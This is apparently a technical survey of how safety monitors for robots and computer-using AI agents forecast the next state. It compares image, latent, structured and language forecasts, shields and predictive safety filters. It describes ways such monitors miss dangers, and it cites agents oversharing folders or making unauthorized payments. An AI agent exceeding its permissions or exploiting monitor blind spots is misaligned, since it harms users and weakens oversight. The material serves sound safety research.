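# What level of abstraction a safety monitor should use when forecasting an agent's next state

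## What a safety monitor forecasts before an action runs

A safety monitor examines each action an agent proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it runs. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car, or a program that uses a language model to operate a computer or phone for a user. These checks matter most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a stranger. Some monitors consider only the proposed action and the current situation. Others forecast what the action would lead to and judge the forecast. To do this, they need a world model, which predicts what follows from taking a given action in a given situation.

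A forecast's level of abstraction is the form it takes. A monitor can predict an image of what the screen or camera will show next, a vector in a space learned by a neural network (a latent forecast), the values of named variables (a structured forecast), or a description in words. Classical control works with quantities that a designer has picked, such as position and speed. Roboticists who start from camera images often predict in a learned space, and several recent monitors for phone and computer agents predict in words. Each form keeps some facts about the future and drops others, so the choice affects which dangers the monitor can catch.

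### The check in four steps

A predictive monitor reads the current observation, predicts the result of the proposed action, checks the prediction against a safety rule, and allows, blocks or replaces the action. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version for agents that operate phone apps by tapping. The model receives a screenshot and the proposed tap, then writes a short description of the screen that would follow, adds a label of "safe" or "unsafe", and gives a reason. The tap goes ahead only if the label is "safe".

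One of their training examples shows why it helps to separate prediction from judgement. The task is to buy a white T-shirt in the Amazon app, the agent proposes to click the checkout button, and the predicted consequence is that the payment page opens. The action is labelled "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent would be making an unauthorized payment. The forecast is surely right, but the label is more debatable, since the user did ask for the shirt. A better world model would not help a monitor that predicts the outcome correctly but misjudges whether it is safe.

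The safety rule may be as simple as a minimum distance for a robot, or it may come from written policies. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer, which uses a language model to extract rules from written safety policies. Its world model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If none of the agent's candidate actions scores below a threshold, the agent receives the predicted risks, revises its plan and proposes something else. SeerGuard instead ends the task with a refusal.

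Refusing a command is not always enough to keep a moving machine safe, because a car that receives no command keeps rolling. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes control theory's solution, the safety filter, which combines a monitor with a fallback policy that can keep the system safe and a scheme for overriding the original command. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the last moment, which interferes least but can make the motion jerky. Others compute, at every cycle, the safe command closest to the one the task controller issued. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same design to AI systems that converse with people.

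*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasts used as a gate, where an action runs only if its forecast passes, from forecasts that the agent reads as advice and may ignore. Strictly speaking, a component is a safety monitor only if it acts as a gate. SafePred does some of both, since it holds back a risky action and also tells the agent why.

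### What the monitor observes, and when it is too late

The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including what no sensor shows. The observation is the part that reaches the agent or monitor, such as a screenshot or a camera image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a cooking robot. An ordinary colour camera does not measure a pan's temperature, so the monitor may be unable to tell whether the pan is overheating. The same camera does show spilled rice. But if the rice is in an opaque bottle, the camera does not show whether there is anything inside to spill, and the monitor recognises the accident only after it has happened. The missing information has to come from another source, perhaps a heat or touch sensor, because a better predictor cannot supply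 it.

The definition of unsafe also needs care. The failure set contains the states that are safety violations, such as a collision. The unsafe set contains every state from which the agent can no longer avoid the failure set. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, with no room to swerve, the car is already in the unsafe set, although it has not yet hit anything. A monitor that forecasts a tenth of a second ahead and checks only for collisions would forecast a car 28 metres from the wall and let it continue.

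Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, state the standard definition, which comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $f(s,a)$ is the next state after action $a$, and $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin that is negative exactly in the failure set. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the best value that any available action can lead to. The next state's value depends on the state after it in the same way, so $V(s)$ is the lowest margin along the best possible future. The unsafe set is the set of states where $V(s)$ is below zero. The car's best option is to brake at once. If the wall were not there, the car would stop 10 metres past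 the wall's position, so its value is 30 − 40 = −10.

A monitor can avoid short-sightedness in two ways. It can forecast one step and check whether the predicted state is in the unsafe set, or forecast many steps and check whether any predicted state is in the failure set. The number of steps is called the horizon.

Testing against the unsafe set requires computing or approximating $V$ beforehand, so that the function already includes the long look-ahead. The filters that Wang and colleagues cover don't even need an explicit forecast while the machine is running, because they evaluate such a function at the current state, sometimes together with the proposed command.

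A long horizon avoids the need for $V$ but relies more on the world model. In model-predictive shielding, which Kim and colleagues use for the pouring task, the world model predicts the outcomes of the robot's next several planned actions. The monitor switches to a backup plan if the highest failure probability along the way reaches a threshold. Zhao and colleagues use the term "iterative" for this kind of forecast, in which each predicted outcome is the starting point for the next. A direct forecast estimates the risk several actions ahead without predicting the steps in between. SafePred forecasts directly, describing the next screen and, separately, the action's longer-term effect on the task.

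### Two actions at four levels

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an office assistant whose user asks it to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which the human resources department (HR) has left there temporarily. The sheet contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may read, but nothing in the file listing reveals this. Suppose the assistant proposes to create a link that opens the folder to anyone, instead of adding the engineer by name. Agents do act this freely. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, quotes one that "just went ahead and shared the entire folder" of client contracts with two people.

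In Nakamura and colleagues' robot example, an arm is about to lift an open bag of sweets. If it yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill, and after a certain point slowing down or turning the bag no longer helps. The failure set contains the states where sweets are on the table. The unsafe set also includes the earlier states where the table is still clean but the spill is certain.

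The following forecasts, with made-up values, show how each action might look at the four levels.

| Level | Sharing the folder by link | Lifting the open bag |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A screenshot of the sharing window, with "Anyone with the link" and "Viewer" selected | A camera picture from a moment later, with the bag tilted and a few sweets at its mouth |
| Latent | (0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …), perhaps several hundred numbers | (−0.88, 0.42, 1.95, …), from a network trained on the robot's camera images |
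| Structured | type: anyone; role: reader; inherited by: 3 files, one with audience: HR only | bag tilt: 70°; upward speed: 0.4 m/s; sweets outside the bag: 0 |
| Language | "Anyone who has the link can now read the folder and the three files in it." | "The bag tips and sweets begin to slide out." |

An image forecast predicts the next observation. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make one for a phone screen. An image generator can draw the screenshot directly, or a language model can write code for the page, such as HTML, which a program then renders. Even a perfect image shows only what the real observation would show. The real sharing window would not show that one of the files contains pay guidance, so an accurate image of the window would not show it either.

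For a latent forecast, a network called an encoder compresses the observation into a vector, and a transition model predicts the next vector from that one and the action. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in the vector. Nakamura and colleagues used 544 of them in one of their simulated tasks. A classifier, trained on examples that people or programs have labelled as safe or failed, then classifies the predicted vector. This suits the bag of sweets because nobody has to write a formula for a spill. An engineer could train a similar system on screenshots, but someone would still have to label links as harmful or harmless.

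A structured forecast suits the folder well because the software already stores access in named fields. Google's *REST Resource* page for Drive permissions gives each permission a type (user, group, domain or anyone) and a role such as reader or writer. Google also documents that permissions on a folder pass down to every file and subfolder inside it. A program can therefore work out who will gain access without using a neural network. Wu and Gong's monitor, Sentinel, does this with a graph of people, documents and groups. It copies the graph, adds the connection the action would create, and checks seven conditions on the copy. Since the graph records that the reference sheet is for HR only, the check detects the problem. Sentinel can allow the action, block it or ask for clarification.

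The bag is harder to describe with named variables. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists tracked points, symbolic predicates (statements such as "the cup is on the table") and physical variables as possible ingredients. Some of these, such as the gripper's speed, are easy to get, but variables that describe the loose sweets are not. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that symbolic models struggle when observations do not map cleanly onto predefined symbols. The record in the table also shows the danger of a short horizon. It has zero sweets outside the bag, so a test for failure would find none, although at that tilt and speed the spill may already be certain.

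A language forecast can describe the whole next state or only the change. Xu and colleagues point out that a description of the change is short when little changes, but fails when the next page is entirely different. Yu and colleagues chose language forecasts for SeerGuard because they think safety on a phone often depends on what an action does, not on how the next screen looks. Whether the sentence about the folder mentions the restricted sheet depends on what information the language model had. For the bag, "begin to slide out" is easy to understand but doesn't give a speed or time.

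### Guards that do not forecast

Chen and colleagues call a guard reactive if it assesses the current state and the proposed action without predicting what comes next. They object that such guards can miss delayed harm. For example, an agent setting up a programming project might change the computer's main Python version to get the code running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade at that moment, but it breaks the package manager and other services that need the old version.

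*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) specifies the inputs of a typical reactive guard: the user's instruction, a screenshot with a machine-readable list of the elements on it, and the proposed action. The guard answers "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) chooses between executing the action, asking the user and refusing.

A reactive guard might well stop the public link, since overly broad permissions are a familiar hazard that *OSGuard* lists. But it would have trouble telling the harmless version of the onboarding folder from the one with the HR sheet, because the instruction, the screen and the click are the same in both. A predictive guard with only the screenshot would have the same trouble. Sentinel's advantage here comes mostly from its access to the permission records and only partly from forecasting.

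Reactive and predictive guards also differ less than their names suggest. *OSGuard* defines an unsafe action by the side effects it would cause or enable, so a guard that labels actions correctly must take consequences into account somehow, even if it never writes them down. A predictive guard states its forecast explicitly, so a person or another program can inspect it before the action runs and check afterwards whether it was right. How useful these checks are depends heavily on the form of the forecast.

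### Four demands on a forecast

The forecast should have fidelity, meaning that it matches what would happen in the respects the safety rule depends on. A predicted screenshot with the wrong wallpaper does no harm, but one that shows "Restricted" where the real screen would show "Anyone with the link" could lead the monitor to approve unsafe sharing. Abstraction is a risk whenever it gives a safe state and an unsafe one the same representation. In an example from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a robot's filter can react to an obstacle only if the encoder keeps information about it.

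The amount of computation matters because the monitor runs again for every action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, count 196,608 numbers in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 32 to 256 in a typical latent vector. The image is at least 768 times as large, and a multi-step forecast in pixels has to produce an image for each step.

Engineers also need to know how a forecast tends to fail so they can plan for it. Xu and colleagues report that image generators garble text, rendered code cannot reproduce photographs, and descriptions in words may lose the layout of the page. Garbled text is easy to notice, but a fluent sentence that leaves out the third file looks just like a correct one.

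Lastly, the forecast must be checkable, meaning that a person or program can compare it with the rule before the action runs and with the outcome afterwards. For the folder's access record, this takes a few lines of code. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use software tools, checks the stored sharing state to verify file sharing and does not count an agent's own claim to have shared a report as evidence. A monitor could compare a predicted record with that stored state field by field. It could also compare a predicted latent vector with the encoded next observation, but the difference would be a number without a unit, and nobody could tell from it whether strangers had gained access.

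These demands conflict. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that predicted pixels are easy to inspect but can require a lot of computation. Latent vectors are much smaller, but people cannot read them. Named variables allow exact checks, but only of what somebody thought to name. The right balance also depends on the action. The office assistant can usually wait a few seconds for an answer, and the relevant facts are in a database. The robot arm needs its answer while the bag is moving, and no database holds the positions of the sweets.

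## The case for structured state: shields and model-predictive safety filters

With named variables, an engineer can write a safety rule exactly. "The tank must not overflow" becomes level < 100, which a program can check without interpreting a picture or a sentence. If the engineer also has a model of how the variables change, an algorithm can work out beforehand which actions keep to the rule indefinitely, and a mathematical proof can back the result. The proof covers the real tank only if the tank stays within what the model allows. But it covers every situation in the model, including those that never came up in a test, whereas a neural network's high test score gives no assurance about untested situations.

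### Shields

A shield is a monitor that overrides any action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Bloem and colleagues. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent tries many things at random early on, before it has learned what is dangerous, so it needs protection starting with its first step.

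The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The agent's job is to save energy, so it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield can ignore the heater.

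The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "at every step, the level is below 100". A program translates the rule into a safety automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks the rule. For the tank, the automaton must track how recently the valve changed. The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists what could happen next without assigning probabilities. With the valve open, the level may rise by 0 to 2 litres in a second.

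The algorithm then combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and its environment. The environment picks any next reading that the model allows, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states that don't yet break the rule and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force a loss, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states are the winning region, which is everything outside the unsafe set. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow lies in the winning region.

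For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield enforces two limits that do not appear in the designer's rule. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres could drain away.

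A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the agent to propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the agent may submit a ranked list, and the shield runs the first safe action on it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both versions enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action would risk a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

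The guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the model excludes. Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second. Under the construction, any such departure is a win for the agent, so the shield would permit every action from then on. A practical system would need a separate alarm to detect these departures.

In the experiments, building a shield took two seconds or less. One test used a simulated car in an arena of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In another test, an agent played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images alone, while the shield read the depth, oxygen supply and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The agent and its monitor therefore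 don't have to work at the same level of abstraction, but outside a simulator, someone has to install sensors to measure quantities such as the oxygen supply.

### Shields that allow for chance

Treating the environment as an opponent makes sense for a water tank, but in traffic it would be paralysing, since any other driver could swerve at any moment. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a Markov decision process instead, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A program called a model checker then calculates, for each action $a$, the lowest achievable probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after taking it. If that risk is $\text{val}(a)$ and the safest available action has risk $\text{val}^*$, the shield permits $a$ when

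$$\delta \cdot \text{val}(a) \le \text{val}^*$$

The designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where 1 allows only the safest actions and 0 allows all of them. With $\delta = 0.5$, an agent whose safest option carries a 1% risk may take any action with a risk of up to 2%. If its safest option carries a 20% risk, it may take one with a risk of up to 40%. The rule always leaves the agent at least one allowed action, but it doesn't cap the total risk. Researchers are still working on overall guarantees, including Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

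Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots, and the shielded agents committed fewer violations and performed better than the unshielded ones. To measure risk, the model needs only the positions of the agent and the others moving around it. It can leave out which rewards the agent has already collected, and tracking those would double the number of states with each additional reward. The reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. This is a strong argument for named variables, because a designer can see that a variable has no bearing on the rule, delete it, and know that the calculated risk will be the same.

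Jansen and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting how the other characters moved in training arenas, and they say that the results are only as valid as the model. More recent work, such as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also builds shields on learned models.

### Shields without an abstract model

Sometimes an exact simulator is available but nobody has written an abstract model. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) used the Atari 2600 emulator as the world model. The console's state fits in 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, so a program can try an action in the emulator and inspect the result. Before each move, the shield simulates every continuation up to a fixed number of steps, then picks the agent's preferred action among those whose continuations are all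 safe.

The researchers wrote 43 safety properties by hand, such as not letting the gun overheat in the game Assault. They checked five well-known types of game-playing agent without a shield. All five violated 24 of the properties, and only four held for every agent. A shield that looked three steps ahead fixed all the violations that the researchers considered simple.

Longer searches quickly become impractical. The console allows up to 18 actions at each step, so three steps give 5,832 sequences and ten steps give more than 3.5 trillion. In the game Bowling, hundreds of frames pass between a bad throw and the ball missing every pin. The water tank's shield has no such limit because it works with 602 abstract states and can solve the safety game for all future time. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned latent model.

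### A backup plan for every action

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so they don't form a short list of game states. Control engineers often handle such systems with model-predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of commands, carries out only the first, and then plans again. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) adapts this method into a monitor called a predictive safety filter, which allows an action only if it can find a backup plan that starts with that action and ends in a safe state.

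In the simplest version, the agent proposes a command $u_L$, and the filter looks for a plan of $N$ commands that solves this problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S$$

The function $f$ is the world model, $X$ contains the permitted states, and $U$ contains the commands that the machine can carry out. The terminal safe set $S$ is a region where some simple controller is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car on an empty road, $S$ could be all states in which the car is stationary. If a valid plan can start with the agent's own command, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that can start a valid plan.

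If the filter fails to find a new full-length plan at some later step, it follows the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. If the model is exact, one valid plan at the start therefore keeps the system safe indefinitely, even though each forecast has limited length. The filter also avoids computing the whole unsafe set in advance. In exchange, it rejects harmless actions whose only safe continuations take more than $N$ steps to reach $S$.

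Real models contain errors, and the errors grow along the plan. The full version of the filter therefore plans with limits that become stricter at each step. At step $i$, it shrinks them by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the margin for model error, and $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback can pull the system back towards its plan, with smaller values meaning faster correction. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any $\epsilon$ there is a level of model error below which the guarantee holds. If the error stays below that level and the filter finds a plan at the start, the system remains within its limits at all times with a probability the designer chooses.

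The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without going past 185°. The terminal set was the region near the bottom, where the pendulum moves slowly and the motor can switch off. The filter let the pendulum climb only while it could find a way back to that region within 20 steps. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of data, the learner reached the top without breaking a limit. The same learner without the filter did break them. With the researchers' settings ($\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$), the formula shrinks the limits by about 20% ten steps ahead and by 38% at the end of the plan, which is a lot for a system with two variables.

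Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

### A cart, a wall and a coarse grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the boundary of the unsafe set beforehand. It uses the value function from the previous section, $V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$, which gives the lowest margin along the best possible future, so a comfortable margin later cannot make up for a collision now. An algorithm can start with $V = \ell$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each round. As Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision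 Models*, the result also provides a backup policy, which chooses the action with the highest $V(f(s,a))$.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 4 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. At distance $d$ from the wall and speed $v$, the value of its state is $V = d - v^2/4$, the gap that would remain if it braked at once. The agent proposes to keep going at the same speed for another half second, which would bring the cart 2 metres closer to the wall.

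If the cart is 4.5 metres from the wall, it is still safe, with half a metre to spare. The proposed action would not itself cause a collision, but it would leave the cart 2.5 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 4 metres. The value of the forecast state is therefore −1.5, and the filter blocks the action. A predictive safety filter would also block it, because no plan that starts with this action stops the cart before the wall. If the cart is 6.2 metres from the wall, the same action leaves 4.2 metres, which is enough room to stop, so the filter allows it.

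Now suppose that the monitor is a shield that stores distance and speed only in whole units. It places the cart in the cell "6 to 7 metres away, at 4 to 5 m/s", so the cart may be 6 metres away and moving at 5 m/s. In that worst case, the cart would have 3.5 metres left half a second later and would need 6.25 to stop, so the shield must block an action that is in fact safe. The cart could not stop in time even if it braked immediately. The shield must therefore treat the whole cell as unsafe and intervene earlier to keep the cart out of it.

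An abstract model like this is a sound over-approximation, meaning it includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. So a proof that nothing in the model leads to a collision also holds for the real cart. However, the shield must also guard against situations that exist only in the model, such as the cart moving at 5 m/s. The proof of minimal interference doesn't rule this out, because it compares the shield only with others built on the same model.

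A finer grid makes the shield block fewer safe actions. With steps of 10 centimetres and 0.1 m/s, the worst case is a cart 6.2 metres away at 4.1 m/s. It would have 4.15 metres left and need 4.20 to stop, so the shield still blocks the action. Halving the speed step to 0.05 m/s lets the action through. The grid, which covers distances up to 10 metres and speeds up to 5 m/s, has then grown from 50 cells to 10,000. A computer handles that easily, but six variables with 100 values each would need a trillion cells. Tabbara and colleagues note that traditional reachability analysis does not scale beyond a few dimensions, so they train a neural network to approximate $V$ and lose the exact guarantee.

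A model error can also make the filter unsafe. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 5.3 metres to stop. A filter that assumes 2 m/s² would still allow the action 6.2 metres from the wall, and the cart would hit it. To be safe on wet floors, the designer has to assume the weaker braking all the time and block the action within 7.3 metres of the wall.

### Rules for agents that use software

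In software, the named variables often exist already, as they did for the shared folder. The hard part is forecasting how a tap or tool call will change them. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* that predicting an action's effect with a language model can be as hard as choosing the action. Their system, VeriSafe Agent, gets the prediction from the app's developers instead.

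VeriSafe Agent uses a language model to translate the user's instruction into logical rules at the start of a task. "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM" becomes a list of conditions (the name is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00, a table is available) that must all hold before the agent may reserve. For each important button, the developer writes a few lines of code specifying how a tap would change the app's variables. When the agent taps the button, the system holds the tap and checks the expected change against the rules. If the agent has selected restaurant S, the condition on the name fails.

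A condition can fail even when the agent hasn't made a mistake. An agent that has to buy three apples may add them one at a time, so the basket is wrong until the third. On ordinary steps, therefore, the agent only receives a warning, and the step goes through if the agent repeats it. On critical steps, such as making the reservation, every condition must hold. The agent has to flag the critical steps itself, which is a weakness because if it forgot to flag a payment, it would get only a warning.

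Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions in 18 apps. In half of the cases the recorded actions matched the instruction, and in the other half the researchers had changed a detail so that they didn't. The system judged 94.3% of cases correctly. When it already had a stored list of the relevant conditions, it judged 98.33% correctly, with four false alarms and one missed error. On 25 longer tasks, the phone agent completed 10 by itself, 19 with the system's feedback, and 23 with feedback and the stored list. When a language model reviewed each action instead, its feedback didn't help the agent complete any of the tasks it had failed. VeriSafe Agent also needs a language model only for the initial translation, so longer tasks take hardly any more computation.

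The researchers had no access to the apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand in place of the developers. The results therefore show how well the check works given a correct forecast, but not how often developers would supply one in practice.

### Learning the forecast from past runs

ProbGuard (Wang and Wei, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, learns to forecast from records of the agent's past behavior. Experts choose a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. The answers form a string of ones and zeros, and the system counts how often one string follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. These probabilities make up a Markov chain, a model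 in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

ProbGuard estimates whether a particular agent will stay safe if it goes on as usual, whereas a shield checks whether a safe way forward exists, whatever the agent tends to do. A new version of the agent might behave differently, which would make ProbGuard's counts from the old version misleading.

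In simulated household tasks, an agent without a monitor had unsafe outcomes in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With ProbGuard set to halt the agent whenever the predicted chance of staying safe dropped below 0.9, unsafe outcomes fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks, so much of the safety came from inaction. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold, unsafe outcomes were 14.07% and completion was 47.74%. That looks like a better trade-off, although a warning doesn't stop an agent that ignores it.

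Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system, where it warned before every violation in seven scenarios. Its longest lead, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its average warning times ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01 seconds, the last of which is too short for a driver to react.

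The method has a statistical guarantee that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability will be within a chosen margin of the true one. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and Wei calculate that the driving models need between 185 and 1,016 runs, and the household models between 530 and about 100,000. They used 30 per scenario or task, so the monitors they tested did not have the guarantee. They also note that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of conditions. More data will not fix the forecast if the list of conditions leaves out something that affects what happens next.

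### A missing variable and a misleading score

SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), a monitor for office and technical agents, illustrates that last problem. It describes an agent's situation with three variables: the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve rules sort the resulting 60 states into risk levels from "safe" to "violated". The rules class an agent as "violated" if it has read sensitive data and then takes an irreversible step with network access, such as sending an email.

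The researchers used 285 recorded runs to estimate the probability that an agent moves from one risk level to another at each step. Multiplying the table of these probabilities by itself gives the risk over several steps. For example, an agent at the "critical" level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stays at that level, so the risk over five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

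When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the "mild" level appeared more dangerous than "critical", with a 46% risk over five steps. This happened because the pooled model didn't account for the type of task. Agents reached the mild level mostly in communication and research tasks, which nearly always led to a violation. When they fitted a separate chain for each of four task types, the higher levels carried the higher risks, as they should.

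The finished monitor caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with 38.2% false alarms. The monitor only looks up a number, which takes less than a microsecond, while the language model needed about 0.6 seconds per step.

These scores are weaker evidence for forecasting than they seem, because task type alone predicts most of the violations. Of the 357 runs, all 100 communication and research runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every non-technical task would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). That is about as good as SafetyDrift, without using any information about what the agent is doing. The forecast may still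 help by letting the harmless early steps of a risky task go ahead, but the test doesn't show that it separates careful agents from careless ones.

The three variables record which tools the agent used, not what it wrote. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the monitor therefore cannot tell whether an agent removed private details before sending an email. If an agent read customer records and sent out a summary without the private details, the monitor would still count this as a leak.

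### Who chooses the variables

The main objection to structured forecasts is that somebody has to decide in advance which variables matter, and some dangers are hard to express in terms of such variables. Tabbara and colleagues make this point about robots in complex surroundings, where it is difficult to define suitable variables, model how they change, and specify failure formally.

Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is the main downside of shielding, but they consider it unavoidable because a monitor needs some way to tell situations where an action is safe from those where it is dangerous. They call the effort of building an abstraction "well-spent", since it made their agents safe and often helped them learn faster. Their car example shows that the abstraction can be very simple. Their argument for having a model is good, but it doesn't establish that the model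 has to consist of named variables.

Lee and colleagues say that app developers already know the variables and keep them in their code, so each one takes only 5 to 10 extra lines. They advise starting with fine distinctions, because coarse ones let errors through, and then merging those that cause false alarms. They considered having a language model define the variables but preferred developers, since a wrong definition would undermine every check that relies on it. Wang and Wei needed about 200 lines of code for the household robot and 250 for the car, and they hope to automate the choice of conditions.

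These replies deal well with the effort of writing variables down, but spills and confidential text raise two other problems. For the open bag of sweets, it is easy to write the rule that no sweets may be outside the bag, but there is no usable model of how dozens of loose sweets slide and tumble. A designer could use a cautious substitute, such as never tilting an open bag by more than 20°. As with the cart on the coarse grid, the robot would then refuse many lifts that would have been safe.

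When an email might leak confidential information, the state is easy to model because a sent email can't be taken back, but it is hard to determine whether the text reveals anything confidential. The shared folder in the previous section avoided this problem only because the access records already stated who was allowed to read the pay guidance. For an email, Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a classifier that reads the content, which takes much more computation per check. Its answer would become another named variable, "contains customer data: yes or no". The monitor could also use the classifier's uncertainty, since *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) shows how a shield can use noisy sensor readings in place of definite values. The rule about that variable would still be exact, and so would any proof based on it. But if the classifier missed one leak in twenty,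 the monitor would let that email go out even though the proof still held.

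## The case for predicting images of the next state

A monitor that predicts images needs no list of variables. Its world model learns from camera or screen recordings from before and after each action, and it predicts the whole picture, including objects that nobody thought to name. Suppose a user tells a robot to close a laptop while scissors are lying on the keyboard. An engineer choosing variables for this task would probably include the lid's angle and the gripper's position but not the scissors, whereas a predicted video could show the lid coming down on them.

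Images preserve layout, icons, colours and the distances between objects, which a sentence or a short list of variables tends to lose. A predicted image also has the same form as a real observation, so any person or program that can judge a real screenshot can judge a predicted one. For example, a user who knows nothing about the monitor could look at a predicted payment page and notice that it belongs to the wrong shop. A latent forecast, by contrast, needs a classifier trained for that latent space.

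Some evidence suggests that the extra detail is useful. *ViMo* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave a phone agent forecasts of what each candidate action would lead to. The agent chose the right action in 46.0% of steps without forecasts, 47.3% with written descriptions of the change, and 50.2% with predicted screenshots. The test had 313 steps, so the difference between screenshots and descriptions was only nine steps. It also measured progress on tasks rather than safety, and SeerGuard's designers expect the look of a screen to matter less for safety.

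### From visual foresight to video models

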